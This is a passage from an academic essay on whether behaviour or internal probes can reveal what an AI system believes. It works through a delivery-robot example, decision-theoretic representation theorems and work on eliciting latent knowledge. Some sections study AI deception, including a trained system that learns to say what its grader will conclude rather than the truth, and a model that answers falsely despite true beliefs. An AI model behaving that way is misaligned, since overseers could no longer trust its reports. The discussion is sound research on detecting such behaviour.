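The clause also matters for deception. On Ward's definition, a deceiver intentionally influences what someone does, the victim ends up with a false belief, and the deceiver does not believe the falsehood. But a system can fail to believe something just because its behaviour doesn't depend on it. For example, a robot might tell every visitor "the door is open", whatever its camera detects, to keep them moving. It believes neither that the door is open nor that it is closed. When Starace and colleagues adapt the definition to algorithms, they also require that the algorithm would behave differently if the claim were true. This robot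 wouldn't, so it isn't deceiving anyone on their version.

### Believing at 0.45

A drawback of the definition is that it can attribute a belief to the robot when the robot is unsure. If $q$ is its credence that the door is locked, going to the door takes $2+8q$ minutes on average. The detour takes 6 minutes, so the robot goes to the door whenever $q$ is below 0.5. At $q=0.45$ the door takes 5.6 minutes on average, so the robot goes there, just as it would if it had seen that the door was open. By the definition, it believes that the door is open, though most people with a credence of 0.45 that a door was locked would say they didn't know.

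This problem gets worse because the robot's choice also depends on the length of the detour. If the detour takes $d$ minutes, the robot goes to the door when $q$ is below $(d-2)/8$. With a 9-minute detour the cutoff is 0.875, so a robot that is 80% confident that the door is locked still tries it, because doing so takes 8.4 minutes on average. Since it would take the detour if it saw that the door was locked, it meets both clauses and counts as believing that the door is open. With a 3-minute detour, a robot that is 80% confident that the door is open takes the detour and counts as believing that it is locked.

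Part of the problem is that the robot has only two options, each of which is what it would do if it were certain. Suppose it can also radio the caretaker, which takes a minute and always gets the right answer. It then expects to take $1+2(1-q)+6q=3+4q$ minutes. With the 6-minute detour, this is the best option for any $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. At $q=0.45$ the robot radios the caretaker, which it wouldn't do if it had seen the door, so it counts as believing neither "open" nor "locked". That describes its state of mind better, but the only change is that the robot now has a radio, and it seems odd that this should remove its belief about the door.

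In a book chapter on belief, Brian Weatherson (2024) describes two baseball fans whose reasoning differs in a way the definition misses. Both can choose between a bet that pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win this year and a bet that pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, takes this as given, and sees that the second bet can't do worse. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and picks the second bet because it is probably better. They make the same choice, but only Sully has ruled out the possibility that another team won in 2004. The robot at 0.45 is much less confident than Mack, but it is like him in that its calculation still includes the possibility that the door is locked when it sets off.

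### Acceptance

Starace and colleagues define "acceptance" as acting as though a proposition is true, with no claim about a mental state. Philosophers had already used the word for something that can differ from belief. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes Bratman's example of someone planning a construction project who has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. To decide whether they can afford to do all the work at once, they take it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. They would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to the closest guess. Their evidence about the costs is the same in both cases, but the consequences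 of being wrong differ. On Bratman's view, a reasonable person's beliefs don't vary in this way from one context to another.

*Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, by Alston, reports that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. He took acceptance to be a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. In his view, only acceptance is voluntary. Alston agrees that feeling matters but thinks that using a proposition as a premise is also part of believing it.

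How to describe the robot depends on whether one follows Cohen or Bratman. Soter explains in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that, for Cohen, people accept whatever they use as a premise, whether or not they believe it. Bratman treats belief as the default background to people's plans, and acceptance as a change to that background. On Cohen's account, a robot that plans its route from what its camera detects is doing something like acceptance, though nobody would call it voluntary, and if it has no feelings, it has no beliefs. On Bratman's account, the camera's information is part of the default background, so it is a better candidate for belief.

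### Varying the evidence and the stakes

If belief follows the evidence and acceptance can follow the stakes, an observer can try changing the evidence and the stakes one at a time. Suppose two robots each have a credence of 0.2 that the door is locked, and the detour takes 6 minutes. With an ordinary parcel, both go to the door, which takes 3.6 minutes on average. Then the caretaker gives each robot medicine that spoils after 8 minutes, and losing it is as bad as a delay of 32 minutes.

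The first robot adds this loss to its calculation. The door now costs

$$2+8q+32q = 2+40q,$$

which is 10 at $q=0.2$, so it takes the detour. The second robot has a standing order to plan as if every door were locked when it is carrying medicine, so it takes the detour too. The stakes have changed both routes, and an observer who stopped there couldn't tell the robots apart.

The two robots respond differently when the stakes stay fixed and the evidence changes. The caretaker radios that he has just unlocked the door, and both robots' credence that it is locked falls to 0.05. For the first robot, the expected cost of using the door is now 4, so it goes to the door. The second robot still takes the detour. If asked how likely the door is to be locked, and rewarded only for accuracy, both robots say 0.2 before the message and 0.05 after it. The second robot's credence has followed the evidence,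 but the premise it plans from has stayed the same, as one would expect if it accepts that the door is locked without believing it.

Paglieri thinks Bratman's examples can be explained without acceptance. On his account, the person planning the construction is cautious because they believe the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and they badly want to avoid financial trouble. This makes them like the first robot, and the explanation is probably right for many cautious people. It predicts that they will stop budgeting for the highest costs once those become improbable enough. If they didn't stop, Paglieri's explanation would be weaker. But an observer who is free to attribute different goals to the person, as well as different credences, can always find another explanation.

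The second robot is also a problem for the two-clause definition. When it is carrying medicine, it would take the detour even if it could see that the door was open, so it fails the responsiveness condition and doesn't count as believing or accepting anything about the door. The person in Bratman's example meets this condition, since they would change their plans if they had signed contracts at lower prices. But Soter describes a lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent while believing the client is guilty. She might defend the client in much the same way even if she had watched the crime happen. What Starace and colleagues call acceptance therefore leaves out some of the clearest cases of what Bratman and Cohen meant by the word.

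Philosophers also dispute whether belief stays the same when the stakes change. Armendt, in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, lists choosing, acting and accepting among the things that properly depend on what is at stake, but not believing. Weatherson disagrees. He thinks that what people take as given normally changes with the question they are trying to answer, just as a driver who uses a street directory would want a different map for a hike. If he is right, a premise that changes with the stakes may still be a belief.

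Even a careful version of the test can fail. Soter notes that someone who completely succeeded at accepting a proposition could reason and act exactly like someone who believed it. The accepter, however, has to keep stopping a contrary belief from having its usual effects, which takes effort, so they are likely to slip when distracted. Such slips may help distinguish acceptance from belief in people, but a robot can follow a standing order without effort. An engineer could look for the order in the robot's program, though it is doubtful whether a probe could tell belief from acceptance in a trained network.

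### Beliefs that nothing depends on

Many ordinary beliefs make no difference to anything their owner is likely to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice, and people who have recently become paralysed, who presumably still have most of their beliefs but can no longer act on them. The robot's situation with the door is similar when the detour takes 12 minutes. Its memory may hold a number that tracks the lamp perfectly, but the number doesn't affect its route.

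Calling such a belief "unidentifiable" could mean that the robot has a belief its behaviour doesn't reveal, or that it has no belief. If the two clauses define belief, the robot has none, and the same goes for the American and the church. Anyone who finds that hard to accept can treat the clauses as a way of detecting beliefs, but would then need another account of what beliefs are.

Another option is to consider choices the agent doesn't face. Weatherson proposes that someone believes a proposition only if there is *some possible* decision in which they would be disposed to take it as given. The decision needn't be realistic, so a bet about churches in Nice would count. For the robot, one could shorten the detour to 6 minutes and see which route it takes.

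But offering the choice might create the belief. Somebody who has never thought about churches in Nice could work out the answer on the spot, knowing that Nice is a French city. A robot might be programmed to check the lamp only when the answer could affect its route, so shortening the detour would make it check. To find out what the robot had already stored, an engineer could cover the lamp just before shortening the detour. If the robot still went to the door on mornings when the lamp had been green and took the detour when it had been red, it must already have had the information.

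Language models have fewer beliefs that they never act on, because answering a question is an action and people can ask them about almost anything. But this means that most of the evidence for their beliefs is what they say.

### Agents that would adapt

The two-clause definition is very broad if it applies to every system. Under it, as under Stalnaker's definition, a thermostat that turns the boiler on believes that the room is cold, since it would leave the boiler off if it detected a warm room. But the definition is about what an *agent* believes, so whether this matters depends on what counts as an agent.

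In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

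Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse becomes aware of this, the mouse should start choosing left. It should do the same if the cheese stays put but the ice starts sending it the wrong way most of the time. If both change at once, right is the better choice again, so an experimenter who changed both together might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

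This criterion resembles the responsiveness condition, but a system can meet one without the other. The responsiveness condition requires that a system would *act* differently if it observed a different fact, whereas Kenton and colleagues require that its *policy* would change if its actions had different results. A thermostat meets only the first condition. If somebody replaced its heater with a cooling machine, it would still turn the machine on whenever the room was cold. The robot with the 12-minute detour fails the first condition because its route doesn't respond to the lock, but it meets the second if it plans by comparing expected times. It would then start using the detour again once it learned that the building work was over.

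Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat alone isn't an agent. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally won't adapt, because its weights no longer change. If only agents have beliefs, and this account of agents is right, many finished systems have no beliefs of their own. This is a problem for anyone asking whether a finished system is deceiving its users.

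The awkwardness may be smaller for systems that can take in new information about their situation. The criterion requires the system to be aware of the change, whereas Flint's test gives the agent no warning. The mouse could become aware through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to inform because one can tell them. One can also tell a language model, in its prompt, that the detour now takes one minute. It may then start answering "detour" even when the lamp is green, with no change to its weights.

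Whether this counts as a new policy depends on how the policy is defined. The rule that maps the lamp's colour to a route has changed, but the rule that maps whole prompts to answers has not, because the sentence about the detour is part of the prompt. The same is true of the robot that compares expected times, whose program also stays the same when the robot learns that the detour is shorter. So before using the criterion to decide whether either system is an agent, a researcher has to specify which inputs count as observations and which count as information about what its actions do.

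## Why behaviour alone does not fix what a system believes

Most of the tests described so far work only if the observer knows what the robot wants, because a different goal can make a different belief fit the same choice. One response is to collect many choices and look for one set of credences and one set of goals that together fit them all. Frank Ramsey worked out how to do this in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1954.

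Ramsey's method starts with an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. To find one, an observer offers bets with two prizes and looks for an event where the agent never minds which prize goes with the event and which with its absence. That event gets probability one half. The observer then uses it to measure utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. If the agent is indifferent between getting $y$ for certain and getting $x$ or $z$ depending on the event, then $y$ is worth exactly halfway between $x$ and $z$. Once the observer has a scale of utilities, bets on any other event $A$ reveal its probability. If the agent is indifferent between $y$ for certain and a bet that gives $x$ if $A$ happens and $z$ otherwise, then

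$$p(A)=\frac{u(y)-u(z)}{u(x)-u(z)}.$$

For example, suppose the delivery robot is indifferent between trying the door and taking a 3.6-minute detour. If each minute is equally bad, its credence that the door is open is $(10-3.6)/(10-2)=0.8$.

Savage started from an agent's preferences among acts, each of which gives some outcome in every possible state of the world. He listed axioms for these preferences and proved that an agent who satisfies them chooses as if maximising

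$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$. Results like this are called representation theorems. Savage's seems to deliver exactly what an observer needs, because only one set of probabilities $p$ fits the preferences.

But $p$ is unique only if a given outcome is worth the same in every state, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Savage's axioms exclude some ways in which an outcome's value could depend on the state, but not all of them. Take any other probabilities $q$ that give every state some chance, and let the utility of $x$ in state $s$ be $u_s(x)=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}u(x)$. Then

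$$q(s)\,u_s(x)=p(s)\,u(x)$$

in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before and the agent makes the same choices.

### Two robots that choose alike

Suppose Robot A has a credence of 0.2 that the door is locked, and it treats every minute spent as equally bad. It expects the door route to take $0.8\times2+0.2\times10=3.6$ minutes, so it uses the door whenever the detour takes longer than that.

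Robot B has a credence of 0.8 that the door is locked, but it minds a minute only one-sixteenth as much when the door is locked. Perhaps a locked door keeps customers out of the office, so a late parcel matters less. Its weighted cost for the door is

$$0.2\times2+0.8\times\tfrac1{16}\times10=0.9,$$

and for a detour of $d$ minutes it is

$$0.2\,d+0.8\times\tfrac1{16}\,d=0.25\,d.$$

Robot B uses the door when $0.9 < 0.25d$, or $d > 3.6$. So the two robots take the same route for every length of detour, although one thinks the door is probably open and the other thinks it is probably locked.

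Telling the robots whether the door is locked doesn't help. If they learn that it is locked, Robot A compares 10 with $d$, while Robot B compares $10/16$ with $d/16$. If they learn that it is open, both compare 2 with $d$. They therefore meet the responsiveness condition for the same propositions. Weaker evidence, such as a lamp that is usually right, doesn't help either. If both robots assign the lamp the same reliability, a green light changes their odds by the same factor, and the relative costs of the two routes remain the same for both robots.

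One might try asking them. There are payment schemes, called proper scoring rules, under which an agent does best by reporting its real credence. But this works only if the payment is worth the same to the agent in every state. If Robot B discounts payments as it discounts minutes, it does best by reporting a credence of

$$\frac{0.8/16}{0.8/16+0.2}=0.2$$

that the door is locked, which is also what Robot A reports. A payment that Robot B valued equally in both states would get 0.8 out of it, but the observer would have to know beforehand that it valued the payment that way.

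Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane raised this problem in 1990 with an example about currencies. Someone is equally willing to bet for or against an event when the prize is a dollar. A dollar buys one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. An observer can explain the bets equally well by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to this person either way, which implies a probability of one half for the event, or by assuming that a euro is, which implies one third.

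Ramsey tried to avoid the difficulty by requiring his starting event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care whether it happens. Baccelli objects that this mostly assumes the problem away, because the agent's bets don't show that prizes are worth the same whether or not the event happens.

### Letting the robots change the door

Robots A and B do behave differently if they can affect whether the door is locked. Suppose the detour takes longer than 3.6 minutes, and a button that takes some time to reach unlocks the door. Pressing the button reduces Robot A's expected trip from 3.6 minutes to 2, so it will spend up to 1.6 minutes reaching and pressing it. Robot B won't press the button even if doing so takes no time, because it counts every minute in full once the door is open, which raises its weighted trip time from 0.9 to 2.

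An observer could still explain a single case away. If Robot B also minded a locked door as much as it minds 3.375 minutes at full weight, it would press the button in the same cases as Robot A whenever the detour took more than 3.6 minutes. But with a 3-minute detour, Robot A would spend up to 1 minute on the button and Robot B up to 1.45 minutes, so testing enough different cases would reveal the difference.

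According to Baccelli, the standard view among decision theorists is that choices can reveal an agent's beliefs only if the agent can influence the state of the world. He argues that the choices of some agents that don't maximise expected utility can reveal their beliefs without such influence, such as an agent that considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by whichever set makes it look worst. But he agrees that choices alone can't reveal the beliefs of agents that maximise expected utility and have no influence over the state. Some theorists conclude that we should ask people what they believe. That helps only if they answer sincerely, and a language model's answers are also behaviour shaped by training.

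### Goals and planners

Both robots choose well given their beliefs and goals. An observer who doesn't assume this can explain their behaviour in even more ways. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) describe a policy as the result of applying a planner to a goal. A robot that goes to the door whenever the detour exceeds 3.6 minutes may want to save time and plan well. It may also want to waste time but always pick the route it expects to serve that goal worst, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule about detours. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and goal doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one.

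Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, because many pairs of a goal and a model fit the same behaviour.

People routinely add assumptions, and they are often right to. Anyone who saw the delivery robot would guess that it was Robot A, because Robot B's discount needs a special explanation. But this guess depends on what delivery robots are usually for, and it could be wrong in an office that actually lost its customers when the door was locked.

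### What a robust agent must have learned

Some recent theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion, that a sufficiently competent agent's behaviour reveals a model of the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that keep doing well when their environment changes. On most mornings, the delivery robot needs to know only that a green lamp goes with an open door. But suppose someone turns the lamp green by hand. The door may still be locked if the lamp only shows the state of the lock, but it is now open if the lamp and the lock share a switch. To choose well after this change, the robot has to know how the lamp and the lock are causally related.

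In this setting, the agent learns which change has taken place and then picks a policy. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, altering it by a rule, hiding something from the agent, and doing any of these with a stated probability. The agent's regret $\delta$ is how much lower the expected utility of its policy is than that of the best policy for the changed environment. If an agent has no regret under any such change, its policies determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, though the model may miss weak causal links.

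The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose engineers tell the robot that they will lock the door with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise leave it alone. If the robot's credence that an untouched door is locked is $q$, its credence is now $\alpha+(1-\alpha)q$. With a 6-minute detour, it switches away from the door when this reaches one half. Robot A switches at $\alpha=0.375$, from which the engineers can work out that

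$$q=\frac{0.5-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.2.$$

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's choice must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which holds for a robot that only picks a route but not for one that can press the unlocking button. Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extended the result to such cases in 2025. The best choice must also depend on the environment. The theorem does not cover a few finely balanced environments, such as one in which some variable makes the outcome less certain without changing its average. Above all, the observer must know the agent's utility function.

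Robot B shows why the last assumption matters. It uses the door until its credence in "locked" reaches $16/17$, so in this experiment it switches at about $\alpha=0.71$. Engineers who assumed that it minded every minute equally would calculate an impossible credence of $-0.7$ and realise that something was wrong. Like the button, the experiment distinguishes the robots by changing how likely the door is to be locked.

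But they could still be fooled. Suppose Robot C discounts minutes as Robot B does and always puts the odds that the door is locked at sixteen times what they should be, even when engineers have told it the true probability. The two distortions cancel, so Robot C behaves exactly like Robot A in all of these experiments. Someone could work out the correct probabilities from Robot C's policy, even though the robot itself believes the wrong ones.

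### Success at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. This extends the idea behind the change-of-goal test, that a state which serves many goals is more like a belief. For agents that can pursue sequences of subgoals, Richens and colleagues recover the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result.

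An observer can offer the agent a choice between two ways of meeting a goal. Suppose a robot will try a door on ten mornings, and the door is open on each with probability 0.8. The robot can meet its goal by turning left first and then finding the door open on at most $k$ mornings, or by turning right first and then finding it open on more than $k$. When $k$ is 7, turning right succeeds about 68% of the time. When $k$ is 8, turning left succeeds about 62% of the time. A competent robot therefore switches from right to left when $k$ rises from 7 to 8, and the observer can infer from this that the door is open about 80% of the time.

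If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the observer's estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is a failure rate, so an agent with $\delta=0.5$ succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. With $P=0.8$ and $n=101$, the error is at most about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one with $\delta=0.5$, so an agent that often fails at long tasks can still reveal an accurate model.

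The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, which can be optimal without their policies revealing anything about these probabilities. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's competence condition. Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate models from them, and the models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

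*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Randomising alone doesn't stop an agent's behaviour from revealing its environment, though the extension to random choice requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

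Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's. One might be able to find credences and utilities that fit an agent acting purely at random, but that wouldn't show the agent had learned anything. Their theorem requires the agent to actually succeed, which it can't do by acting at random, and it recovers the *true* probabilities. This makes it a strong result about learning, but we learn less from it about the agent's own view of the world, which Savage's method was meant to capture.

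### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Observers can rarely test an agent under every change or with every goal. Often they have records of its behaviour in one environment and want to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much such records can reveal about what the agent will do. They make prediction easier by assuming that the agent has a causal model, maximises expected utility according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in its training environment.

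In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It knows exactly how patients do on each treatment. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease agree on every result seen so far but differ for these new patients. In one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's record which model it has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

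The records can sometimes rule out a decision in the new environment, and Bellot and colleagues derive a formula that identifies when. Records from several environments can rule out more. But they can't rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, or if the goal it has picked up may differ from the intended one in any way at all. An observer who knows that the two goals usually agree can still set some limits.

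These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the system performs well under *every* change of a certain kind. Somebody who has only watched the delivery robot on ordinary mornings can't tell whether it thinks the lamp shows the lock's state or shares a switch with the lock. They would have to see what the robot does after someone turns the lamp green by hand.

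### Honest answers and predicted grades

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem using two causal models. $\mathcal M^*$ describes the true environment, and $\mathcal M^A$, the agent's subjective model, contains the causes and probabilities that the agent believes exist.

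An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it reports the value that the agent considers most likely, given what it has observed. In symbols, answering that $Y$ has the value $y$ after observing $o$ is honest when

$$\Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)$$

for every other value $\hat y$. They give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and make a rare mistake, a referee who repeats their call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks somebody has bribed them. When this referee overrules a correct call, the decision is also honest and also untruthful, this time because the subjective model is wrong.

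By this definition, Robot A's honest answer is that the door is open and Robot B's is that it is locked, yet both may say "open". If the caretaker rewards true answers and Robot B discounts rewards when the door is locked, "open" is worth 0.2 to it and "locked" only 0.05. Friedl and colleagues say that rewarding true answers makes honesty the best policy even for an agent with false beliefs. This holds for the reward they define, which counts the same whatever the truth is, but Robot B doesn't value rewards that way.

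Friedl and colleagues' main result concerns what happens after training. Suppose the caretaker trains the robot to say whether the door is locked and grades its answers by looking at the lamp. The robot may learn to report the state of the door, or it may learn to say whatever the caretaker will conclude. Because the lamp is always right during training, both policies give the same answers and get full marks. Later, the lamp sticks on green, so the caretaker will conclude that the door is open, but the robot infers from the lack of a draught that it is locked. A robot that learned to report the state of the door says "locked", while one that learned to predict the caretaker's conclusion says "open". Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator.

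They prove two theorems about such systems:

- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the lamp wrongly showed green on wet days, the robot would have to say "open" on those days to get full marks.

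The first theorem has a short proof because much of its conclusion follows directly from the assumption that training is indifferent. Training is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Under this assumption, when two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, nothing guarantees that the system will learn the right one. But real training methods may favour some solutions over others. Plain reporting might be easier to learn than predicting the caretaker's grade, which takes a model of both the lamp and the caretaker. Predicting the grade might be easier if the lamp is much easier to see than the lock. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the system's internal states.

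Friedl and colleagues also assume that humans and the AI share variables. The robot's model would then contain a variable for whether the door is locked, and the question "is the door locked?" would refer to it. A trained robot might instead represent only how hard it has to push before the door moves. A stiff door and a locked one would differ only in degree, and the definition of honesty wouldn't determine which answer was honest. The assumption strengthens the impossibility result in one respect, since the result holds even when everyone shares the same concepts. But without it, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, it may be hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

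### Whether a recoverable model is a belief

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent's observations are enough to settle a question, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers about it will be exactly the truthful ones. Their proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that a very capable agent's *subjective* model approaches the true one. But Richens and Everitt conclude only that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one could work out from the policy anything one could work out from the model. Robot C, for example, makes the best choice after every change, but its subjective model never approaches the true one because its odds are always sixteen times too high. It still gets the answer right when the evidence settles the matter, since sixteen times zero is zero.

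Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they draw no conclusions about what the agent knows. They also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it.

Suppose engineers copy Robot A's answers to the either-or questions about ten mornings, one for each value of $k$, and store them as a list in a robot that has never been near the door. An observer who asked this robot the questions would infer that the door is open about 80% of the time. The list contains that information, but the robot can't use it to choose a route or revise the list if the caretaker changes the lock. However, no list covers goals that nobody prepared for, so success at a vast range of goals is still good evidence that something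 inside a system functions as a model, even though the theorems don't show what it is.

A dispositionalist takes belief to be a pattern in what a system does, and so may attribute belief to any agent that copes with every change and every goal. But Robots A and C share much of this pattern, and their credences differ. An interpretivist could accept that there is no fact about which credence to attribute to a robot that behaves this way. It would then also be indeterminate whether the robot was honest when it said "open".

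A representationalist would look inside the robot for 0.2 or 0.8, which may settle the matter, though not in every case. The robot needs only the product of probability and weight for each state to choose a route. For Robots A and B, these products are in the same ratio, 4 to 1. If training produced a robot that stored only the two products, it would contain no separate credence.

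## When something decoded from a network counts as its belief

A researcher may well find a number inside the delivery robot's network that is high when the door is open and low when it is locked. That number could be the robot's belief about the door, or it could have no effect on what the robot does, like the temperature of its casing. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for judging whether something found inside a language model counts as a belief.

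Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers have to look inside a language model because its behaviour gives them too little evidence. It isn't clear that a model has preferences, and nobody can pay it for an accurate forecast. But researchers can read every activation, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence. The model must also use that mark, along with other information, to work out its output.

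### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

A representation meets the first criterion, accuracy, if what researchers decode from it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy matters because beliefs are meant to help explain why a model performs well, and true beliefs can do that. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accurate beliefs rather than merely *reasonable* ones because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet, though they grant that the weaker standard would be fairer to a model whose developers had trained it on falsehoods. They apply the criterion to easy questions and allow mistakes on hard ones, much as Davidson's interpreter assumes that a stranger is right about whether it is raining.

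Coherence has two parts. The decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, so that for any sentence $A$,

$$\mathrm{cr}(A)+\mathrm{cr}(\neg A)\approx 1,$$

and two sentences with the same meaning should get the same credence. The method should also work on compound sentences, so if it gives a credence for "the door is open" and another for "the lift is shut", it should give one for both together. Theories of rational belief make similar demands, and so does the business of measuring anything. If a probe finds that a model is sure the cup is to the right of the dog but doubts that the dog is to the left of the cup, nobody can say where the model thinks the cup is.

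Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This criterion is mostly practical, because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, but can train a probe only on questions whose answers they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth in a different way for each subject. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. They cite weak evidence that real models are a bit like this. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities differed between positively and negatively worded sentences.

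The last criterion, use, is that the model tends to use the representation as one would use a belief. Suppose it is raining, and a model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because researchers need some idea of the model's goals to predict how it will use a belief. If they change the state for "people" from plural to singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is". But a model that aims to deceive may give a wrong answer even if it has a true belief.

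All four criteria come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein compare them with three that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding when a probe has found a representation of a *linguistic* property, such as whether a noun is plural:

| Harding's criterion | What it requires | Nearest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Accuracy |
| Use | The model uses them in the right way for its task | Use |
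| Misrepresentation | The activations could, in principle, be wrong about the property | None, because it would be redundant |

Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's list. Both lists include use, which is close to Dretske's requirement that a state cause behaviour because of what it indicates. Herrmann and Levinstein call the misrepresentation requirement redundant because anything that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. That holds once researchers have found a representation of truth, but they still need to recognise its errors. If the probe's output is "open" when the door is locked, either the robot has a false belief or the probe has misread its state. An accuracy test counts both as failures, so the robot's next action is a better guide. If the robot heads for the locked door, it probably has a false belief, and if it takes the detour, the probe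 is probably at fault.

### Probes that couldn't cope with "not"

A truth probe's high accuracy proves little. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published probes trained on true and false sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes scored well, but the sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method. It stayed low even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

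So the probes had detected something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. It might have been how closely the parts of a sentence are associated, since "Paris" is associated with "capital of France" whether or not there is a "not" between them.

Adding negations to the training set is an easy way to remove one coincidence, but others are harder to remove. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true and easy to check online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by scientists. These properties coincide with truth on nearly every usable test set, because researchers can only test a probe on questions that people have settled. A probe for the robot would have the same problem if its makers trained it on 1,000 mornings when the caretaker was right about the door. A probe that picked up "the caretaker thinks the door is open" would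 score as well as one that picked up "the door is open", and more mornings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. The makers would need mornings when the caretaker was wrong and the robot had the means to know it.

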